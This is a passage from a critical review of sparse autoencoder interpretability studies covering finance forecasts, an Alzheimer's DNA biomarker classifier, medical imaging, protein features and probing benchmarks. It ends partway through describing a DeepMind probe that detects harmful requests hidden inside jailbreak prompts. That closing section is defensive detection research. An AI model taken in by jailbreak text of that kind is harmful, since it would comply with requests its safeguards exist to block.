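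The choice of layer made a large difference in a similar study. *SAE-FiRE* (Zhang, Liu and Du, 2025) used transcripts of earnings calls, in which executives discuss results with analysts, to predict whether a company's next earnings would clearly beat or miss analysts' forecasts. The training set had 6,147 calls from 2012 and 2013, and the test set had 1,389 from 2014. With Gemma-2-2B, 1,500 SAE features from layer 12 reached an AUROC of 0.657, against 0.628 and 0.634 for two probes on the last layer's activations. SAE features from layers 5 and 20 reached only 0.632 and 0.635, about the same as the probes.

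Zhang and colleagues also summarised the text differently for the two methods. They summed each SAE feature over the whole call but took the dense activations from only the final token. They suggest that the sum captures patterns across the transcript that the final token misses, but a sum of dense activations might have captured them too. A sum also grows with the length of the call, which could itself be informative. The SAE features reached 79.3% accuracy, against 76.1% and 77.0% for the dense probes. One outcome was probably much more common than the other, because accuracy was that high with an AUROC of only 0.657, but the paper doesn't give the proportions.

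The regressions in the Financial Brain Scan also differed in their number of inputs. Each position in Gemma-2-9B's residual stream has 3,584 numbers, so the regression on all labelled features had about twice as many weights to fit as the regression on the dense embedding. Extra weights can capture more but can also overfit without regularisation, and the best penalty may differ between dense activations and features that are mostly zero. Chen and colleagues don't describe the penalty, if they used one.

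Differences between versions of the paper suggest that such details matter. In the September 2025 version, the ratios were 4.91 for the dense embedding and 5.51 for 5,000 features selected by a preliminary regression, an advantage of 12%. In the November 2026 version, which uses economic labels and a different training window, the advantage is 42%, and much of the increase comes from a weaker result for the dense embedding. Chen and colleagues say that restricting the SAE to economically relevant features improves the forecasts, but they don't report the comparison with all 131,072 features that would show this.

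Sparsity might also improve a Sharpe ratio for reasons unrelated to any language model. Han and Qu trained an SAE directly on the daily returns of 433 cryptocurrencies. In an exploratory test, portfolios built from it had a Sharpe ratio of 3.28, against 2.67 for principal component analysis, a standard dense method. The SAE portfolios earned less (13.9 against 18.1, on a scale meant only for comparing methods) but were less volatile (4.2 against 6.8). Han and Qu traced the lower volatility to lower correlations among the selected assets. When they chose the settings strictly in advance, volatility was still 20–26% lower in all five test periods, but the difference in Sharpe ratios was no longer statistically significant. A simple rule of buying the day's losers and selling its winners had a higher Sharpe ratio than any of these models. Retraining the SAE from another random seed produced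 an essentially different set of features, so the lower volatility didn't depend on one particular set. Chen and colleagues report only ratios for their regressions, so we can't tell whether their features raised the average return or reduced its fluctuations.

The Financial Brain Scan has no word-count baseline and no baseline dictionary of random directions. Chen and colleagues build on earlier work in which language-model embeddings beat simpler text methods, but they don't repeat that comparison on their alerts. A word-count baseline would have been hard to beat, since 86 characters is only about fifteen words, and a list of which words occur preserves much of such a short text. Without these baselines, it is hard to say how unlikely a ratio of 5.22 would have been with features that were not the model's own.

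### Which concepts get the credit

Chen and colleagues ranked the features by the average size of their weights in the yearly regressions. Four of the top ten were macroeconomic, with labels about unemployment and gross domestic product, and another four concerned financial markets. The remaining two were "Financial Distress" and "Revenues Growth". They suggest this is because a few broad concepts apply to almost every company, while the predictive value of company-specific concepts is spread over many features.

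In the 2025 version, by contrast, Chen and colleagues sorted general-purpose labels into 17 groups, and sentiment was the most important. None of the 46 topics in the later version is about sentiment, so a feature that responds to good news has to be assigned to another topic or left out. The two versions also measured importance differently. Still, a reader of the 2025 version would have concluded that the tone of the news predicts returns, and a reader of the later one that its macroeconomic content does, though Gemma may represent both.

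In SAE-FiRE, the most important features included "references to urban environments" and "concepts related to economic supply dynamics". Zhang and colleagues believe all of them are relevant to corporate earnings. They illustrate the supply feature with passages from two calls that preceded disappointing earnings, and in both, executives were discussing the price of North American natural gas. A feature that only identified companies exposed to gas prices could have predicted disappointments during a six-month test period, whether or not the model had a general concept of supply.

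Predictive features may also have no clear meaning. In *When Price Charts Rhyme*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained an SAE on a vision model's activations for images of share-price charts. They took the 100 features with the most weight in return forecasts and inspected the charts that activated each one most strongly. Only 30 features had charts that consistently shared a visible pattern. (Hui Chen is an author of both this paper and the Financial Brain Scan.)

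### How later information can enter a forecast

Forecasting past returns is a fair test only if the forecaster has no information from after the forecast date. Researchers call the use of such information look-ahead bias, and a language model's training text can introduce it. Google released Gemma 2 in 2024, so its training text may cover much of what happened to these companies between 2019 and 2024. If that text included a retailer's 2020 bankruptcy, a 2019 alert that merely named the retailer might activate a distress feature. The feature would then predict returns better than it could have at the time, without being any more faithful to the model's units.

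Chen and colleagues reply that the features and the dense embedding come from the same model, so any contamination affects both. The comparison is then fair if memorised facts are equally accessible at layer 20 and at the final layer, which they don't test, but contamination could still inflate the absolute value of 5.22. They also cite evidence that smaller models like theirs are less likely to have memorised the daily returns of individual companies. Zhang and colleagues used Gemma 2 on calls from 2012 to 2014, about a decade before the model's release, and don't discuss contamination.

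Selecting features can also leak information from later years. To compare regressions with 10, 50 or 500 features, Chen and colleagues ranked the features once, by their weights averaged over all the training windows, and used the same set every year. The forecasts for 2024 came from a regression on 2020 to 2023, so returns from those four years helped to choose the ten features used to predict returns in 2020, even though the weights for that forecast came only from earlier data. The ratios of 3.44 for ten features and 3.84 for fifty may therefore be too high. The figure for all 7,278 features doesn't have this problem, because it involves no selection.

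A study can also assume trades that nobody could have made. Han and Qu calculate each signal from closing prices and assume the investor buys at those prices, so they describe their results as evidence about the signal, not as a tradable strategy. Chen and colleagues avoid this problem by using alerts from before 9 a.m. and trading from the market open.

*When Price Charts Rhyme* has stronger safeguards against look-ahead bias. Chen, Liu and colleagues drew each stock's previous 20 trading days as a chart and passed it to DINOv2-S, a vision model that had learned from general images without any data on returns. Their forecast was the average return over the five days following each of the 1,000 most similar past charts. They used a past chart only once its five days were over. From 2001 to 2025, this gave a Sharpe ratio of 2.81. They then fine-tuned the model on charts from 1993 to 1999,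 so that charts followed by similar returns would have similar activations, and froze it before the test period. This raised the ratio to 6.37, or 4.12 after trading costs. When stocks were weighted by company size, the ratio after costs was almost zero.

The same method gave a ratio of 2.47 when it used raw prices and volumes instead of images. These inputs involve no neural network, yet the result was close to the 2.81 of the vision model before fine-tuning, so most of that model's predictive success was available without its representation. The fine-tuned model's 6.37 is much harder to explain in this way.

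### Steering the model's own answers

In a separate experiment, Chen and colleagues used no regression. They gave Gemma each alert and asked it to answer with one letter, P for a positive return or N for a negative one. It answered P for 67.6% of the alerts. They then chose a feature that Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of SAE features, describes as capturing positive sentiment and appreciation, and altered the residual stream at layer 20:

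$$r_{\text{steer}} = r + \alpha\, d_j$$

Here $r$ is the original list of activations, $d_j$ is the feature's direction and $\alpha$ is the strength of the change, which they applied at every token. The share of positive answers fell to 58.4% with $\alpha = -100$ and rose to 77.4% with $\alpha = 100$, with a steady progression in between.

A portfolio that bought the stocks with positive answers and shorted those with negative ones had a Sharpe ratio of 4.24 without steering and 4.51 with downward steering. Chen and colleagues infer that the model was too optimistic and that steering reduced this bias. Steering also raised the average return on stocks with positive answers from 0.95% to 1.05%, so they infer that it raised the model's threshold for calling news good rather than changing answers at random. Prompting was much cruder, since the model gave almost no positive answers when they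 told it to be less optimistic.

The steering experiment is evidence about the model because the altered activations had to pass through the layers above layer 20 to change the answer. If those layers had not used the sentiment direction, the model would have answered P as often as before. The answers also changed in the way the label implies. But in the return regression, the forecasts from SAE features did not depend on the upper layers. The change in the steered answers would be equally good evidence about the model if share prices had moved at random. The rise in the Sharpe ratio adds only that the original answers were too optimistic for this market.

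However, the experiment tested the feature's direction more than its ordinary activity. An SAE feature's strength is zero or positive, but Chen and colleagues subtracted the same amount at every token, including those where the feature was inactive. This can push the activations into states that the model rarely or never reaches by itself. They also report no comparison with random directions of the same length. They chose the sentiment feature by its Neuronpedia label, and it was not on their list of topics, so its success doesn't directly validate the 7,278 features in the regression.

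In other experiments, Chen and colleagues did test the economic features. They strongly activated the top three features for each topic, one at a time, and asked the model to name three financial concepts. In nearly every topic, the words matched the label. For example, "Capital Budgeting" produced "NPV" (net present value). Activating a feature can therefore push the output towards its topic, at least for the roughly 138 features they tried, but this doesn't show that Gemma relies on those features when it evaluates the news.

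A test with a risk-aversion feature was more specific. As Chen and colleagues increased the feature, the model became steadily more likely to choose government bonds over shares. They then asked two questions whose answers don't depend on risk aversion, such as which of two equally risky projects is better when one has a higher value. The model still chose correctly when steered with the feature, but sometimes chose wrongly when told in words to change its risk aversion. If steering had merely disrupted the model's financial reasoning, the model would probably have answered these questions wrongly.

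Chen and colleagues also returned to the model's mistaken forecast that the three-month Treasury bill rate would rise during the 2008 crisis. When they increased a "Quantitative Easing" feature, the model predicted a fall instead, close to the revisions that professional forecasters made. They correctly attribute the change to this feature, since it is what they altered. But they chose the feature after seeing the error, when they knew the forecast had to move down. Any feature that pushed the model towards answering "decrease" might have corrected the forecast, so the result is weaker evidence that the model had erred by neglecting the central bank.

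### Steering forecasts from price charts

In the price-chart study, the model's activations determine which past charts count as similar, so the forecast itself depends on them. Chen, Liu and colleagues could therefore measure how altering a feature affected the portfolio. The fine-tuned model, unlike Gemma, had also been trained directly on returns, which would favour organising charts by what tends to follow them.

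They sorted the 30 features with recognisable patterns into 11 groups. In the first test, they removed the stocks that activated a group most strongly, up to a tenth of all stocks each week. Removing stocks whose charts had an isolated upward spike had the largest effect, but lowered the Sharpe ratio only from 6.37 to 5.90. This test changed which stocks the portfolio could hold, but not the forecasts.

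Next they steered the activations of each current chart away from a feature's direction, left the past charts unchanged, and repeated the search. For a feature that responded to charts with large daily price swings, the ratio fell to 2.32 at the strongest setting. The average for four such features was 3.45. Chen, Liu and colleagues infer that these features help determine which past charts the model retrieves. They suggest that steering had a larger effect than removal because it changed the search for every stock.

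Part of the loss may come from moving the activations a long way in any direction. Chen, Liu and colleagues did not steer in random directions for comparison, but they did steer 11 features that match textbook patterns, such as upward momentum. At the same setting, the average ratio for these features was 4.72, so even features not selected for predicting returns caused a considerable loss. The four features selected for prediction lowered the ratio further, to 3.45, which suggests that they matter more to the search. However, the comparison somewhat favours them because all four came from the groups whose removal had already hurt the portfolio most.

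## Studies that predict diagnoses and biological properties

Dying cells release fragments of DNA into the blood. In January 2026 the interpretability company Goodfire published *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers*, a study of a neural network classifier that detects Alzheimer's disease from those fragments. The neuroscience company Prima Mente had built the classifier on top of Pleiades, its seven-billion-parameter model of human DNA. The study reports that the classifier relies mainly on the lengths of the fragments, and that a much simpler model given only length measurements can also detect the disease. The simpler model's success is evidence that fragment lengths are associated with the disease, but it doesn't show that the classifier relies on them.

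Pleiades learned to predict the next token in a DNA sequence. Each token is either one letter of the sequence or a mark for a methyl group, a chemical tag that helps control which genes a cell uses. Earlier research had linked Alzheimer's to changes in methylation but not to fragment length, so Goodfire expected methylation to matter most.

Prima Mente trained the classifier on blood samples from 81 people in an Oxford University study, about half of whom had been diagnosed with Alzheimer's. It kept only fragments from regions of the genome where methylation differs between relevant cell types. The classifier, itself a transformer, combines Pleiades' activations for the fragments in each region into one vector. It then combines the region vectors into a single vector for the patient and uses that to predict the diagnosis.

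Goodfire first trained probes on the last layer of Pleiades, which supplies the classifier's input. The probes recovered a fragment's methylation and length accurately, and its location in the genome less well. Their success with length is unsurprising, since length can be found by counting the letters in the input. Goodfire then trained an SAE on the same layer and estimated each feature's contribution by gradient attribution, a sensitivity method similar to the one Chen and colleagues used on Gemma's economic forecasts. It attributed most of the classifier's performance to nine features, all strongly correlated with fragment length.

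### Evidence about the classifier

A feature gets a high attribution only if small changes to it would change the classifier's output, so the attribution, unlike a successful prediction, is evidence about what the classifier uses. The probes could decode both methylation and length, but the attributions suggest that the classifier relied mostly on length.

The estimate could still be wrong, because gradients describe the effect of very small changes and removing a feature is a large one. It may also depend on the attribution method. *A Monosemantic Attribution Framework for Stable Interpretability* (2026), which concerns Alzheimer's diagnosis with language models, reports that existing methods disagree considerably. A direct test would be to ablate the nine features, for instance by setting them to zero, and measure how much worse the classifier became. The post describes no such test. A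 separate page, Goodfire's *How we identified a novel class of biomarkers for Alzheimer’s detection*, lists ablation as a step in the project, but the purpose was to study subtler signals that the dominant ones had masked, and the page gives no results.

Even a successful ablation would show only that the classifier uses these nine features. It would not show whether Pleiades uses them to predict the next letter of DNA, a task that doesn't require a diagnosis.

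Finding nine features for length doesn't mean that Pleiades represents length in nine units. When Goodfire plotted the activations along their three main directions of variation, fragments of increasing length formed a smooth U-shaped curve. Length is a single quantity that the SAE covers with several features of varying specificity, and a larger or sparser SAE might well divide the curve differently. Goodfire also measured how sharply the curve bends, and suggests that the model devotes extra capacity to biologically meaningful lengths. One is 167 letters, roughly the DNA that winds around one protein spool plus the stretch that links it to the next. But the post describes the curvature at 167 as a minimum in one passage and a peak in another, so it is unclear what the measurement shows.

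### Evidence about the disease or the samples

For the simple model, Goodfire computed seven statistics of fragment length in each of 354 regions, which gave 2,478 candidates. It resampled the training set 100 times, ran its selection procedure on each sample, and kept the 11 candidates selected in at least 90 of them. A logistic regression on those 11 reached an AUROC of 0.78 on 25 people from a different cohort, the Oxford Project to Investigate Memory and Ageing (OPTIMA).

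This regression uses no activations, so it would still have scored 0.78 if the attribution had been mistaken and the classifier had relied on methylation. The attribution could also have been right even if the regression had failed, because the classifier might have learned a pattern in length that held only for the original 81 people. Interpretability contributed the idea of trying length. Goodfire describes this as "hypothesis triage", which is close to the use that Peng and colleagues recommend for SAEs.

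The regression also measures something slightly different from the nine features. The nine features respond to the lengths of individual fragments, while the regression detects which regions have short fragments compared with the same person's other regions. Goodfire ranked the regions within each person to reduce differences between batches of samples, so the ranks would stay the same if all of one person's fragments were 10% shorter.

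With 25 people, the estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.56 to 0.95. A model using only methylation scored 0.55 (0.29 to 0.79), and one using only estimates of which cells the DNA came from scored 0.54 (0.31 to 0.78). The intervals overlap too much to establish that length is the better predictor. A model using all three kinds of measurement scored 0.84 (0.66 to 0.97).

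Goodfire also tested the final model on people with Parkinson's disease, and it scored 0.51 (0.41 to 0.62). This is good evidence that the model doesn't detect neurodegeneration in general. It is weaker evidence against a fault in the data, because the Parkinson's samples could lack a quirk in how the Alzheimer's samples were collected.

The post acknowledges most of this. It calls the work an early proof of concept on a small sample from a limited population, and says that length may be predictive because it tracks the disease or because it correlates with confounders. Interpretability can't show which explanation is right, because the classifier would use length either way. Goodfire's promotional page, *Life Sciences*, is less cautious and calls the result "the first major finding in the natural sciences" to come from reverse-engineering a foundation model.

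Confounders are a serious concern when measuring DNA fragment length. In *Long-read sequencing identifies aberrant fragmentation patterns*, Berman, Erdman and colleagues (2026) examined blood from 89 patients with the same broad type of cancer. Samples from the hospital near the laboratory waited at most six hours for processing, while those from more distant hospitals waited up to 24. During the longer wait, blood cells released long fragments of DNA into the tube. When they divided the samples into fifths by share of long fragments, the two highest fifths came entirely from the distant hospitals, so fragment length partly indicated which hospital a sample came from.

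Very short fragments had a different explanation. Berman and colleagues concluded that they were real but probably reflected inflammation, not a process specific to cancer. Several of the measurements in Goodfire's regression concern fragments shorter than the core of one spool, so their signal could likewise be biological without being specific to Alzheimer's, although the Parkinson's result counts somewhat against that.

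Other studies offer mixed evidence on how much handling matters. *Evaluation of pre-analytical factors affecting plasma DNA analysis* reports that, across 219 clinical samples, fragments were shorter in blood processed immediately than in archived samples. But fragment size did not differ significantly among three careful collection methods tried on 23 healthy volunteers. Age also has an effect, according to *Genomic and fragmentomic landscapes of cell-free DNA in aging and disease*, which covered 1,446 people. The patients and healthy people in Goodfire's training set had similar ages, so age is unlikely to explain what the model learned. The ranking step would remove any handling effect that changed lengths equally in every region, but not one that changed some regions more than others. A confounder would have to work in the same direction in both cohorts to produce the 0.78.

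A larger study would settle much of this. Goodfire says that validation in larger cohorts is under way, but there seems to be no independent replication yet. The most similar study is *Cell-free DNA fragmentomes for noninvasive detection* (2026), which sequenced blood DNA from 1,576 people, some with neurodegenerative conditions. It focuses on liver disease and describes fragmentation as largely unexplored outside cancer.

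### How a scanner can predict a disease

Medical images have the same problem. Suppose a specialist centre contributes 1,000 scans, 600 of which show a disease, and a screening clinic contributes 1,000, 100 of which show it. The two sites use different scanners, and a feature responds only to the specialist centre's scanner, perhaps to the texture of its image noise. The feature is active on 86% of the diseased scans and 31% of the healthy ones, so its AUROC is 0.77 over all 2,000 scans, although it is only 0.5 within either site.

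Testing at a third hospital, or separately within each of the first two, would probably expose the problem. Splitting the scans at random into training and test sets wouldn't, because both sets would contain the same mixture of hospitals.

A confounded feature may still be a working part of the network. For example, a model that learned to compensate for each scanner's noise might need a unit that tracks that noise. Confounding undermines the claim that the feature detects the disease, but it doesn't determine whether the feature is faithful or whether the model uses it.

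In *EXPOSE*, Witte, Lennartz and colleagues (2026) looked for scanner features in a model of tissue images from prostate cancer patients. All the images came from the group's collection in Hamburg, so the study covers differences in scanning and tissue preparation but not between hospitals. The collection included 8,141 tissue samples that were each scanned on both scanner A and scanner B. Because the tissue was the same, any difference between the two images of a sample had to come from the scanning.

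Witte and colleagues trained a linear classifier to tell the scanners apart using 3,840 SAE features. They zeroed the features that pointed most strongly to scanner B, then trained another classifier on scanner A's images alone to predict whether the cancer would return within five years. They tested it on four more sets of images, which had been prepared or scanned in unfamiliar ways. The average AUROC was 0.614 with the model's original activations, 0.609 with all the SAE features, 0.610 with 256 of them zeroed and 0.622 with 3,500 zeroed.

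The improvement over the original activations is less than 0.01, and on one of the four sets the features left after masking did worse than the original activations (0.586 against 0.605). Masking 3,500 features also leaves only 340, and a classifier may generalise better with fewer inputs, whichever ones remain. Witte and colleagues masked random features for comparison, but they report the effect on how the images cluster, not on relapse prediction. So it isn't clear that removing scanner information caused the improvement. The features with large weights for relapse tended to have small weights for the scanner, which is better evidence that the SAE partly separates biology from scanning.

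### Brain scans, and what simpler methods recover

Age is a confounder in almost any study of dementia, because healthy brains also change with age. Nerrise, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *GeoSAE*, dealt with it directly. They trained SAEs on BrainIAC, a model of brain MRI scans, and labelled each feature by its partial correlation with clinical variables. If $r_{jc}$ is the correlation between feature $j$ and variable $c$, and $a$ is age, the partial correlation is

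$$\rho_{jc\cdot a} = \frac{r_{jc} - r_{ja}\,r_{ca}}{\sqrt{1-r_{ja}^2}\,\sqrt{1-r_{ca}^2}}$$

Suppose a feature has a correlation of 0.5 with age and 0.2 with diagnosis, and diagnosis has a correlation of 0.4 with age. The numerator is then $0.2 - 0.5 \times 0.4 = 0$, so age accounts for the whole relationship between the feature and diagnosis. Without the adjustment, every feature in the study correlated more strongly with age than with diagnosis, so none counted as a feature of Alzheimer's.

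Nerrise and colleagues predicted which of 926 people with mild cognitive impairment would develop Alzheimer's; 343 did. The study is unusually useful because it includes many alternatives to the SAE.

| Inputs to the prediction | Number of inputs | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Age, sex and a genetic risk factor | 3 | 0.643 |
| All activations | 768 | 0.687 |
| Principal components | 16 | 0.734 |
| Features of a standard SAE | 16 | 0.737 |
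| GeoSAE features, most often active | 16 | 0.746 |
| GeoSAE features, chosen at random | 16 | 0.574 |

The 16 chosen features easily beat the full activations. An SAE can't add information to the activations, so the full activations probably did worse because 926 people are too few to fit 768 weights. Principal component analysis, which doesn't optimize for sparsity or interpretability, achieves nearly all of the same improvement. An ordinary image network that Nerrise and colleagues trained from scratch on the same scans reached 0.729, so most of the predictive success didn't require BrainIAC.

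The random features' low score shows that the choice of features matters, but not that the SAE found the right directions. The 16 chosen features were the ones active most often, and a feature that is rarely active provides little information about most patients. A better test would compare the SAE features with other directions that are active equally often. The principal components come closer to that, and the gap between them and the SAE features is only 0.012.

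Some of the features correlated with things other than the disease. Between 11 and 29 features in each layer correlated with the scanner's manufacturer. They were concentrated in the last three layers, where the prediction also became worse. In the layer that predicted best, 26 of 161 features correlated with taking memantine, an Alzheimer's drug. Nerrise and colleagues suggest that medication changes the brain's structure, but doctors prescribe memantine to people whose disease is already apparent, so these features may instead detect advanced cases.

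The features' typical strengths in an Australian cohort of 690 people had a correlation of 0.97 with those in the original cohort, compared with 0.74 for a standard SAE. This suggests that the features aren't specific to one dataset. The prediction of Alzheimer's remains untested in the Australian cohort, because only 11 of its members with mild impairment went on to develop the disease.

### X-rays, CT scans and a network with random weights

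A feature may also predict a diagnosis by detecting the treatment. *MedSAE* (Renzulli, Lepoutre et al., 2025) trained an SAE on MedCLIP, a model of chest X-rays and their reports, and used another model to name the features. One was named "Severe right-sided pneumothorax with significant subcutaneous emphysema and multiple lines/tubes in place". A pneumothorax is air trapped around the lung, and doctors often treat it by inserting a tube. If the feature responds mainly to the tube, it will predict the diagnosis well on most X-rays but miss untreated patients, whom doctors most need to find.

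Renzulli and colleagues measured how specific each feature was by calculating how widely its correlations spread over the medical findings in the dataset. The average entropy was 2.25 bits for SAE features and 2.38 bits for MedCLIP's own dimensions, equivalent to an even spread over 4.8 and 5.2 findings, respectively. This difference is small, and the researchers had picked the SAE settings that did best on this measure.

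The difference was larger for the names, which Renzulli and colleagues scored much as Korznikov and colleagues scored theirs. Accuracy exceeded 70%, against 50% for guessing, for 21 distinct names of SAE features but for only two of MedCLIP's dimensions. However, the SAE had 8,192 features and MedCLIP only 512 dimensions. *A gene informed benchmark for BioScoring of pathology foundation models* (2026) warns that a larger set of features has more chances to match something, and avoids this problem by sorting every model's features into the same number of groups. In Renzulli and colleagues' study, though, the overall distribution of scores also favoured the SAE, and randomly reassigning the names lowered the scores.

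A stronger control is to run the same analysis on an untrained network. Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026) did this in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, using 909,873 CT and MRI images. They trained SAEs on two vision models, BiomedParse and DINOv3, and on a copy of BiomedParse with random weights. They held back all the scans from three of the ten institutions for testing, which protects against the hospital problem.

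According to the paper's abstract, ten features recover up to 87.8% of downstream performance. The task was identifying anatomy rather than diagnosing disease, and the dataset excludes pathological cases. The percentage is a share of the AUROC, which is 0.5 for random guessing. BiomedParse's full activations scored 0.907, so the ten features scored about 0.80. Random guessing would recover 55% by the same calculation. Measured from 0.5, the ten features kept about 73% of the performance, which is still a good result for so few features.

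The best SAE on BiomedParse, using all its features, scored about 0.82, while SAEs on the random network scored between 0.61 and 0.65. The images and the network's architecture therefore can't fully explain the result, and the features reflect something BiomedParse learned. Among these studies of diagnosis and biology, this is the clearest evidence that prediction depended on the model's training, though it doesn't show that the features are a faithful decomposition.

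The random network also shows that a good reconstruction proves little. Its SAEs explained up to 91.5% of the variance in its activations, about as much as the SAEs on the trained model, even though those activations contained little information about anatomy.

The evidence that features have a single meaning is less clear than Wesp and colleagues suggest. They scored the ten best features of each SAE by how consistently the same organs appeared in the images that activated them. Scores ranged from 0.036 to 0.394 for BiomedParse and from 0.038 to 0.202 for the random network, so the ranges overlap. DINOv3, a model with no medical focus, scored 0.356 to 0.714. Wesp and colleagues also found that a judging model could usually match the most coherent features to their descriptions, but they left the random network out of that test because they thought it lacked meaningful structure. Including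 it would have shown how often the judge succeeds when a network lacks such structure.

### Features that match biological annotations

Researchers can also compare features with the labels that biologists have spent decades assigning to proteins and genes by hand. The Swiss-Prot database, for example, records which parts of a protein bind to other molecules and which families the protein belongs to. The share of features that match depends heavily on the matching rule. In *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026), a team of GPT-5 agents wrote biological descriptions for all 16,384 features of an SAE on the protein model ESM-C. *RumiFold* (2026) used a stricter rule, which required a match with Swiss-Prot, on another 16,384-feature SAE for ESM-C, and only 21.3% of the features qualified.

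RumiFold is a language model that predicts protein structures and takes ESM-C's activations as input. In an SAE trained on RumiFold's own activations, 13.7% of features matched Swiss-Prot annotations, compared with 1.1% for an untrained dictionary and 21.3% for the ESM-C activations. Much of what matched in RumiFold could therefore have passed through from ESM-C, and RumiFold's processing may have made the annotations harder for an SAE to find. *RumiFold* calls the labels descriptions, not causal tests, because nobody removed or added a feature. The percentages may be too low, since a missing entry in Swiss-Prot counts as a failure to match.

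Model size also matters. *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compared the three-billion-parameter and eight-million-parameter versions of the protein model ESM2, using dictionaries of 20,480 features for both. SAE features matched 233 of 476 Swiss-Prot concepts on the large model and, depending on the type of SAE, 72 or 95 on the small one. Both models received the same kind of sequence, so the difference must come from how they processed it. But one of the large model's SAEs produced 2,677 matching feature-concept pairs, or about eleven features for each concept it found. A match therefore doesn't identify one feature as the model's unit for "binding site", and many of the eleven may be fragments or variations of something else.

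Features can also match known groups of genes without capturing how the genes affect one another. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) analysed two models of gene activity in single cells. In one model, scGPT, 31.0% of 24,527 features matched established annotations. The paper found that the features contained little information about which genes control which. Genes that work together are often active together, so a feature could match an annotated group by detecting that correlation.

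Some researchers draw only cautious conclusions from such matches. *Screening of Biosecurity Features in Metagenomic Data with Evo 2 Probes* (2026) looked for features of the genome model Evo 2 that were more active in certain annotated regions, such as those involved in antibiotic resistance, and concludes only that they "may" encode a relevant signal. *Genome-Factory* (2025) presents a software library that lets users relate SAE features to outside measurements, and calls its method an initial step, not a fully validated tool. One measurement it suggests is sequence length, which can be predicted without a model.

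Designing new proteins is a more demanding use of matched features. *Generative modeling of intrinsically disordered protein regions by reinforcing sparse autoencoder features* (2026) does this for stretches of protein that have no fixed shape. For each of several cell compartments, the researchers chose the 30 features most characteristic of proteins found there and trained a model to generate sequences that activated them. A separate predictor, ProtGPS, then estimated whether the new sequences belonged in that compartment. For the nucleolus, a structure inside the nucleus, the average score rose from 0.14 to 0.99. When the researchers trained the model to activate 30 random features instead, the score reached only 0.17.

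The method didn't always work. For small structures called P-bodies, the matched features lowered the score from 0.17 to 0.05, while random ones gave 0.27 on average, with very wide variation. The random sets were also a somewhat easy comparison, because the generated sequences activated only about 60% of the features in them, compared with 99% of the chosen features for the nucleolus. Still, the large gains for some compartments show that the features carried enough information to guide a design, which a match with a database would not show. But the reward depended on which sequences activated the features, and the researchers never altered a feature while the model was processing a sequence.

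## Benchmarks that detect known labels in text

Researchers can compare a protein model's features with annotations that biologists compiled by hand. Nobody has a list of the concepts that a language model uses, so there is no direct way to check whether an SAE has found them. For several years researchers mostly measured how accurately an SAE could reconstruct activations with a given number of active features. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the weakness of this measure with a hypothetical SAE that has unlimited features and gives every activation vector its own. This SAE would reconstruct the activations perfectly with one active feature at a time, but it would explain nothing.

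In 2025 two groups tried a different test, reasoning that if SAE features are close to the concepts a model uses, they should help with some practical task that other methods already do well. Both groups chose to detect labels that people had assigned to text, such as whether a tweet is happy or a request is harmful. They tested whether a probe on SAE features could do this better than a probe on the original activations.

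This is harder for an SAE than predicting well. An SAE can't add information to the activations, so its features can do better only by making the right answer easier to find. With thousands of activations per token and only 50 labelled examples, many directions separate the positives from the negatives perfectly, and many of those will fail on new text. If one SAE feature matched the label, a probe would need only that feature and a threshold. Such an advantage would be evidence for the SAE's choice of directions in a way that an accurate share-price forecast is not.

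### A test on 113 datasets

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, collected 113 datasets, each with a yes-or-no label. The labels range from ones that sound easy, such as whether a named athlete plays basketball, to hard ones, such as whether a headline appeared on the front page. They ran each text through Gemma-2-9B and kept the layer 20 activations for the last token.

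To build an SAE probe, they measured how much each feature's average strength differed between the positive training examples $T_1$ and the negative ones $T_0$:

$$\Delta_j = \left|\frac{1}{|T_1|}\sum_{i\in T_1} z_{ij} - \frac{1}{|T_0|}\sum_{i\in T_0} z_{ij}\right|$$

They kept the 16 or 128 features with the largest differences and fitted a logistic regression to them. The baselines were five standard methods, including logistic regression on the activations and a small neural network.

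A researcher who tries many SAEs and reports the best test score will exaggerate their value. Kantamneni and colleagues avoided this with a procedure they call the "quiver of arrows". For each dataset, they picked the method with the highest validation AUROC and recorded its AUROC on separate test data. They did this once with only the baselines and once with SAE probes added. The difference in test AUROC is what a practitioner would gain from having SAE probes available. It can be negative, because an SAE probe may score highest on the validation data but do worse on the test data than the baseline chosen without it.

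With up to 1,024 training examples, the procedure picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and average performance fell slightly. This didn't surprise Kantamneni and colleagues, since plentiful data lets an ordinary probe find a good direction without help. They therefore made the task harder in four ways:

- **Scarce data:** they used as few as two training examples.
- **Class imbalance:** they varied the share of positive examples from 5% to 95%.
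- **Label noise:** they flipped up to half of the training labels.
- **Covariate shift:** they tested probes on altered versions of eight datasets, for example with the text translated or with cartoon characters in place of historical figures.

SAE probes gave no meaningful improvement on average in any of these conditions. In the last two conditions, validation results would have poorly predicted test results, so Kantamneni and colleagues compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression. Logistic regression did better under covariate shift.

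Their results also show that a comparison can mislead when one probe uses more of the text than another. Researchers at Anthropic had earlier reported a slight advantage for SAE probes that used each feature's maximum strength over the whole text. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried this, SAE probes won on 19.6% of datasets, up from 2.2%, but the competing probes still used only the last token. The share fell to 8.7% once the baselines included a probe that learned which tokens to attend to. The study of earnings calls by Zhang and colleagues has the same imbalance.

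Kantamneni and colleagues used layer 20 because the baselines did best there, which may have put the SAEs at a disadvantage. A model might represent a label with one or two features at an earlier layer and spread it over many by layer 20, which would hurt a sparse probe more than a dense one. They repeated the main experiments on another model, Llama-3.1-8B, and compared eight SAE designs from 2023 and 2024. The newer designs were not significantly better.

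### Harmful requests in unfamiliar forms

In *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks* (2025), Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied a single label in more depth. They wanted to detect prompts that ask for something harmful, including prompts with a jailbreak, which is text meant to trick the model into complying. They expected SAE probes to do well on unfamiliar prompts because a probe that depends on a few features, such as danger or violence, should have less opportunity to learn accidental patterns in the training data.

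The training set had 4,046 prompts. Some harmful requests came with jailbreaks. Other prompts contained harmful text but asked for something harmless, such as a word count. Smith and colleagues built the unfamiliar test set of 3,850 prompts with different datasets, jailbreaks and harmless tasks, such as repeating the text in capital letters.

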